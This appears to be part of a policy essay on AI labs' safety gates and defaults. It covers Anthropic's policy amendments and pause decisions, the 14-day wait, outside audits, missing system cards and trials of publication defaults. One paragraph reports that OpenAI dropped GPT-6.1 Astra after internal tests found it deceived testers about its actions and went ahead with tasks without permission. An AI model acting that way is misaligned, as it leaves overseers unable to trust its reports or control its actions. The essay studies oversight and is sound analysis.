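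When the system interrupts a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. In software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. Stopping the task is probably the stronger default, because a user who wants the job finished may approve the action without much thought, much as a manager might sign a one-line exemption form.

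### Work that a gate can force

A forcing function is a rule that gets work done by holding up something people want until the work is finished. According to Karnofsky's February 2026 account, Anthropic's policy worked well as a forcing function for jailbreak resistance and less well for security, while its higher thresholds gave staff a reason not to declare them crossed.

Work on jailbreaks may have gone better than work on preventing theft partly because progress on jailbreaks is easier to see. Staff can attack a filter a thousand times and count how often it fails. Security against theft is harder to measure, because a company with no known thefts may have excellent security or may have failed to notice a theft.

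The amount of work a safety rule requires also affects whether a company keeps the rule, so a stricter requirement can lead to less safety work than a lenient one. Suppose a launch is worth $100 million to a company, and weakening its own safety rule would lose it trust worth $40 million. If the required safeguards cost $15 million, the company will build them. If they cost $90 million, it will weaken the rule because that is cheaper, even though the launch would still be worth $10 million after paying for the safeguards.

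Protection against state-backed thieves seems to have been the expensive case for Anthropic. Outsiders can't do much to make such work cheaper, but they can make the rule harder to change by criticising the company for changing it or by writing the rule into law.

### Changing a requirement before it applies

Anthropic narrowed one of its security requirements in May 2025, about a week before it first had to meet it. The requirement, part of the ASL-3 safeguards that the company switched on later that month, covered theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The amendment excluded theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights.

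The narrower requirement is defensible, because it is very hard to stop skilled employees from stealing something they need for their job, and a company that promises to may be promising too much. But those employees are also among the people best placed to steal a model, and Anthropic had known for months that it might soon need the standard.

The timing matters because a lab can amend a requirement instead of recording an exception to it. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and launched without meeting it, it would have had to record a departure from its policy. After the change, it could launch in full compliance. An auditor who counted only exceptions after the amendment therefore couldn't tell whether the launch met the old requirement.

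To judge a late amendment, outsiders need to know whether the launch would have met the old requirement. If not, the amendment is what allowed the launch. A lab could show this by publishing an assessment against both versions whenever it changes a requirement shortly before the requirement applies.

Late changes can also make a rule stricter. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, just as Astra became the first model to reach the framework's highest threshold. Axios reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that OpenAI was adding stronger monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. People who write a rule years in advance will get some things wrong, and often find out only when a model approaches the threshold. A ban on late amendments would therefore prevent useful corrections as well as changes made for the lab's convenience.

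### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The old commitment already had an escape clause in a footnote. The original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

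The rewrite reversed the default for future safeguards, though both versions allow strong or weak ones. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger protection if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

If Anthropic can't tell how well a competitor protects its models, it has no grounds for going beyond the lower level of safeguards under the new policy, whereas under the old one it would have kept its safeguards strong because it had no grounds for using the escape clause. This uncertainty is likely to be common, because labs keep many details of their security secret.

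The change applies to future safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. The company set further safety goals in a separate roadmap, but does not treat them as binding.

Critics objected most strongly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on it, and that breaking it will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. In an online discussion of the change, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another thought some people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast",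 and that the company was responsible for this.

Karnofsky also defended the change, saying he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. His earlier writing had presented such commitments as a route to regulation, with escape clauses in case other developers did not follow. Political support for slowing AI had since fallen well short of his hopes. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

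GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They thought a company that couldn't build the required safeguards in time could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and argue that it was adding little to the overall risk, or openly drop the commitment. They preferred openly dropping it, partly because using the escape clause would reward the company for playing down its own risks. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to ever really pause.

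But a promise can affect decisions even if the company would probably break it. GovAI's researchers point out that launching without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. In the earlier example, this is the 40 that the company loses by weakening its rule. Once the commitment is gone, the company has less to lose by proceeding, because it has no promise to break. The researchers conclude that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

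They also suggested gates that Anthropic could easily have added, such as requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain level of ability. Mowshowitz thinks the powers of executives and the board to veto large advances are among the few parts of the new policy that matter. He calls the rest "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

### Pauses without a commitment

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models even though it had dropped the commitment nine months earlier. Chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed the pause in November 2026 and said the company's misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

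Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

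These decisions suggest that a company may hold back a model even when no written commitment forces it to. They also fit the prediction that a default has the least influence on top executives, who can depart from it in either direction. Anthropic's leaders could pause without a rule requiring it, and under the old policy they could have rewritten the rule to avoid a pause.

The measures have different defaults. Anthropic is holding back new models until the filters improve, so the hold continues if nothing changes. Pretraining has a target date, so it will probably start on schedule unless somebody decides otherwise. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to another postponement if safety and security work falls short. In both cases, Anthropic judges for itself whether it has done enough.

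In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would let the government block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. GovAI researchers had argued in March that Anthropic's own reasoning implied it should push harder for regulation. A law can bind every company, unlike a single company's promise, which matters if rules work only when all companies follow them.

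### The 14-day wait

Amodei announced a different kind of gate in the same essay. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment. Amodei also wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and allowing a government agency to extend the period.

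The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. A fixed wait is much easier to apply than a safety case because staff don't have to agree on how dangerous a model is, and pressure to interpret the evidence favourably can't shorten the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much difference such waits would make. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The estimates concern two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers in its field and can fully automate AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

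| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the model probably underestimates this slightly. The pretraining delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait but has a much smaller estimated effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic's commercial position even if it barely postpones dangerous capabilities.

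The single delay has little effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they have, so the training run starts later but benefits from what they learned. The waiting period, by contrast, restricts the models that speed up research, and it applies again to each new model.

A simplified calculation shows how much research time a lab loses each time the wait recurs. Suppose a new model lets the lab do research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model. During the 14-day wait, the lab completes 14 days of work with the old model. The same work would have taken about 9.3 days with the new model, so the wait delays research by about 4.7 days. In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *D* days delays research by *D* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

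| Research speed with the new model | Days lost per 14-day wait | Days lost over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 | 17 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 | 28 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 42 |

These numbers are invented, and Lifland's model is more complicated, but the example shows why the default matters more as AI does more of the research. If a new model hardly helps, using the old one for two more weeks barely delays the work. If it doubles the pace, each two-week wait sets the work back a full week. With a default, the lab also doesn't have to decide to slow down each time, which would get harder as the models became more valuable.

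The published estimates depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and somebody has to decide which ones do. If a lab improved a model in many small steps and none of them counted as advancing the frontier, the wait might never begin.

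The 14-day estimate also assumes that the wait stays in place while AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. That is when a company would lose the most by waiting, and Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. If competitors don't wait, one of them could reach either milestone on the original schedule. Lifland also stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are medians from a wide range of possible outcomes.

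Other proposals from the AI Futures Project go much further. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs do AI research using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year.

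A cap on AI R&D compute would slow research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment matters more as AI takes over more of the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as equally good or slightly better and would ideally combine the two. Both policies require someone to decide what counts as capabilities research, but the same model may write code for a safety project one day and help with a training method the next, and a single improvement to a lab's software can serve both kinds of work.

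The two-week wait could give staff time to test a model before it helps build its successor, but the rule as Amodei announced it does not make the model's use depend on the results. If no other gate applies, the model goes into research use on the fifteenth day unless somebody stops it.

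## Outside audits, and how a lab could test its own defaults

Much of the evidence about labs' evaluations and gates comes from the labs themselves. Outsiders have tried to check it by scoring companies against their promises, but they can usually score only what the companies publish. A lab could learn more about its own defaults by logging exceptions and by running trials for some kinds of decisions.

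### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two researchers independently scored every company on every criterion, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, the companies met 53 percent of the criteria, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

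This method has its own defaults. The researchers gave a company a zero whenever they found no document showing that it had kept a commitment, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company with good security might not have published anything about it. For watermarks on audio and images, the default favoured the companies. Those that made no such models generally passed anyway, which helped raise the average to 92 percent, compared with 84 percent among companies that did make them.

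*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, from the data they train on to how people use their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40, but the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Some of the fall was real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

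A company can also improve these scores by assigning someone to write a report for the index, without changing how it builds or tests its models. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to submit their own reports, the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because companies released information they had not published before. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports again scored considerably higher.

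In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The indicators cover policies, benchmark results and safety incidents, but a few have little to do with safety practice, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now.

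This index comes closest to assessing decisions when it examines who has the power to make them. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI, no procedure linked a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that just discloses little.

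### Late and missing system cards

Anyone can check whether a company published a system card when it released a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, although it had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on major models that advanced the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote Google's reply that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

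Google denied breaking its commitments. According to Fortune, it had so far released only a "preview" and planned to publish the full technical report when it made the final version of the model family available. But the public could already use the preview. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust and asking it to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A footnote in Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, similarly describes Gemini 2.0 Pro as "released as an experimental model only". If labels like these can postpone a safety report, the company decides when the report is due.

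OpenAI had a different reason for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1 in 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The exemption is sensible if the company has already tested a stronger model with similar abilities, but OpenAI decided for itself that the exemption applied. Earlier that year, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

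xAI has repeatedly released models without a card. It launched Grok 4 without one in July 2025, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The next month it published a safety policy, and it soon broke that policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The watchdog AI Lab Watch pointed out the breach, as Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, recounts. In 2026, after SpaceX had bought xAI, the combined company launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company did the same with Grok 4.6 on 12 August. It does not seem to have given a public reason for either omission.

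A company that promised a model card and didn't publish it has broken its promise, but the missing card is only weak evidence that it skipped testing. Google may have finished every test of Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, as it maintains. A card published on launch day is equally weak evidence that the test results influenced the decision to launch, because the company might have launched the model regardless of the results.

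### Why audits seldom reach decisions

To find out whether an evaluation changed a decision, an auditor has to know what the company was planning before the test. Companies rarely publish such plans, and a plan that a company abandons may leave the auditor nothing to score. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that in internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

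This is one of the clearest cases of tests changing a lab's plan, but an audit of the system cards published at launch could easily miss it, because OpenAI never launched the model. It is also unclear whether a written rule required OpenAI to drop the model or its leaders chose to.

Auditors with access to internal records could find out more. Even the reviewer who does Anthropic's roughly annual compliance review could check non-public dates and documents. Anthropic has to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports. It also has to investigate and document staff reports that it may be breaking its policy, and update the board on them every quarter. A reviewer who compared these records with the company's software might have found out much sooner that contractors were using models without the biological weapons filters.

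Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Unlike Anthropic's review, these audits won't be voluntary, so they could cover developers that publish very little. Auditors will learn more about decisions if they can read launch plans and meeting minutes as well as the published framework.

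### What a lab could record

Without waiting for an auditor, a lab could log who asked for each exception, when and why they asked, and what the approver decided. The log should start from a list of all finished papers or new models, because a list of requests leaves out everyone who didn't ask.

Suppose a lab finishes 80 papers under a closed default. Authors ask to publish 30 of them, and approvers grant 24 requests, refuse 3 and leave 3 unanswered. The approval rate among answered requests is 89 percent, which makes the default look easy to override, but only 30 percent of the 80 papers are published.

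Waiting times can mislead in the same way. If the 27 answered requests took six days each and the other three have been waiting for 90 days, a lab that counts only answered requests will report an average of six days. Including the unanswered requests raises the average to more than 14 days so far, and it is still rising.

Before anyone sees an evaluation's results, the team should write down its plan, including the launch date, the intended users and the safeguards, and which results would change that plan. Otherwise a manager can later say a delay was planned all along, or decide that a worrying score was never important.

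Counting changed plans isn't enough either. Suppose a lab runs 20 required evaluations and changes its plan after four of them. If five evaluations had worrying results and the lab changed its plan after four of those, it responded to most of them. But if the four changes were launch delays that followed clean results, the evaluations may have had no influence.

### A trial of a publication default

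A log can show how often people depart from a default, but not what they would have done under another one. To find out, a lab could set aside papers with potentially dangerous findings for individual review, then randomly assign half of the rest an open default and the other half a closed one.

A year after each paper was finished, the lab would check whether it had been published. Every paper should count towards the group it started in, even if the author got an exception. If the lab moved papers with exceptions to the other group, the open group would gain the papers whose authors were keenest to publish, and the lab would overestimate the default's effect.

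The number of papers needed in each group, *n*, depends on the share published under the closed default, *p*₁, and under the open one, *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a default with no effect would appear to have one in about 5 percent of trials. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 60 to 75 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.1875 = 0.4275. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 149, so the lab needs about 150 papers in each group.

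| Share published, closed default | Share published, open default | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1,468 |
| 60% | 70% | 354 |
| 60% | 75% | 150 |
| 60% | 87% | 39 |

The last row shows a rise of 27 percentage points, the average Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices. The first row shows a rise of 5 points, like the one among economists who could offset their travel emissions. A lab that finishes 100 suitable papers a year could detect the larger rise within a year, but would need almost 30 years to detect the smaller one.

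### Contamination and gaming

Colleagues talk, so the two groups may influence each other, a problem called contamination. An author whose paper has a closed default may see a colleague's paper come out automatically and ask for the same. If this narrowed the gap between the groups from 15 percentage points to 10 (for example, 62.5 versus 72.5 percent), the lab would need 341 papers in each group instead of 150.

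Assigning whole teams to a default reduces contamination, but papers from the same team tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of papers per team and *ρ* measures how alike a team's papers are, from 0 to 1. With 10 papers per team and a *ρ* of 0.1, the lab needs 1.9 times as many papers, or 285 in each group. That is more than 150 but fewer than 341, so assigning defaults by team would be worthwhile here.

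Teams can still affect one another if they share reviewers. Suppose the reviewers have time to clear only 200 of the 300 papers in the trial, and normally clear 100 from each group. If the open default gets 15 more papers cleared, reviewers have to clear 15 fewer from the other group. The trial will show a gap of 20 percentage points even though the lab publishes no more than before. To detect this, the lab should compare the total number of papers it publishes with the totals from earlier years.

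Staff may also game the measure, especially if their managers want a particular answer. A team could split one paper into three, publish a two-page summary so that it counts as a success, or delay calling a paper finished until it gets the default it wants. The lab can prevent some of this by listing projects before it draws the defaults. It could also ask people outside the team, who don't know which default applied, to judge whether each paper in a sample contains the main findings.

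The same goes for tests of speed. If approvers know that the lab is tracking their average response time, they can bring it down by quickly refusing difficult requests.

### Too few launches for a trial

No lab could run this trial on frontier launches, because at six a year it would take 50 years to reach 300. Suppose a lab tried it with six launches, putting three under a gate that holds models until someone clears them and three under one that lets them proceed. Even if all three launches in the first group were delayed and none in the second, the result would not be significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, in one of every ten such trials. It would also be irresponsible to assign a possibly dangerous model to the looser gate by coin toss.

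A lab can instead compare launches before and after it changes a gate. It will learn more from each launch if it uses a finer measure than whether the launch was delayed, such as the share of required tests that staff finished before the decision. But models, competitors and laws also change, so the lab may credit the gate with a trend that would have happened anyway. The New York opioid trial avoided this mistake by having a comparison group. Without one, a lab can at least use records from several launches before the change to check whether the measure was already rising.

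Introducing a rule in stages works better where many teams make similar decisions. Suppose 24 teams regularly modify models for internal use, and the lab wants to require a fresh safety test each time. It could apply the rule to six more teams, chosen at random, each quarter. If testing increases just as much among teams that haven't started yet, something other than the new rule is responsible. Every team has the rule by the end of the year, which is easier to justify than withholding it from half of them. The lab should test the riskiest models from the beginning and leave them out of the comparison.

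A lab could also experiment on reviewers without affecting a real launch. It could give them the files from past launches, with the form preset to "proceed" for half the reviewers and "wait" for the rest. This would measure how much the preset changes their recommendations, though people may be more careful, or under more pressure, when a real product depends on the answer.

### Organisations that ignore their own results

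A lab that runs a good trial may still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a nudge unit between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested letters and e-mails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. From 2021, the researchers asked each city department whether it had adopted what it tested. Departments had done so after only 27 percent of the trials.

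The trial results made little difference to which ideas cities adopted. Cities adopted 30 percent of the ideas that had a statistically significant benefit and 25 percent of those that had no benefit or did harm. The experts DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed had expected 47 and 11 percent.

Whether the city had already been sending the letter mattered much more. When a trial changed the wording of an existing letter or e-mail, the city kept a tested version 67 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the trial introduced a new one. The same gap appeared within individual cities, and for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. After a trial of a new letter, the default was to send nothing, and somebody would have had to set up a new routine to change that. With an existing letter, staff were going to send something anyway.

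Because of this inertia, the ideas that cities adopted improved the outcomes they targeted by an average of only 0.89 percentage points. Adopting every effective idea would have raised that to 2.70. City employees told DellaVigna and colleagues that it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

The cities had not chosen at random which letters would be new, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, a lab would be wise to test a default on a form its researchers already fill in, rather than on a separate one that disappears when the trial ends. Its leaders could also agree beforehand that a successful default will stay unless they vote to remove it.

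Lab leaders may want to remove an open default for a reason that did not apply to the cities. If the default works, the lab will publish papers that its leaders would rather have kept private.
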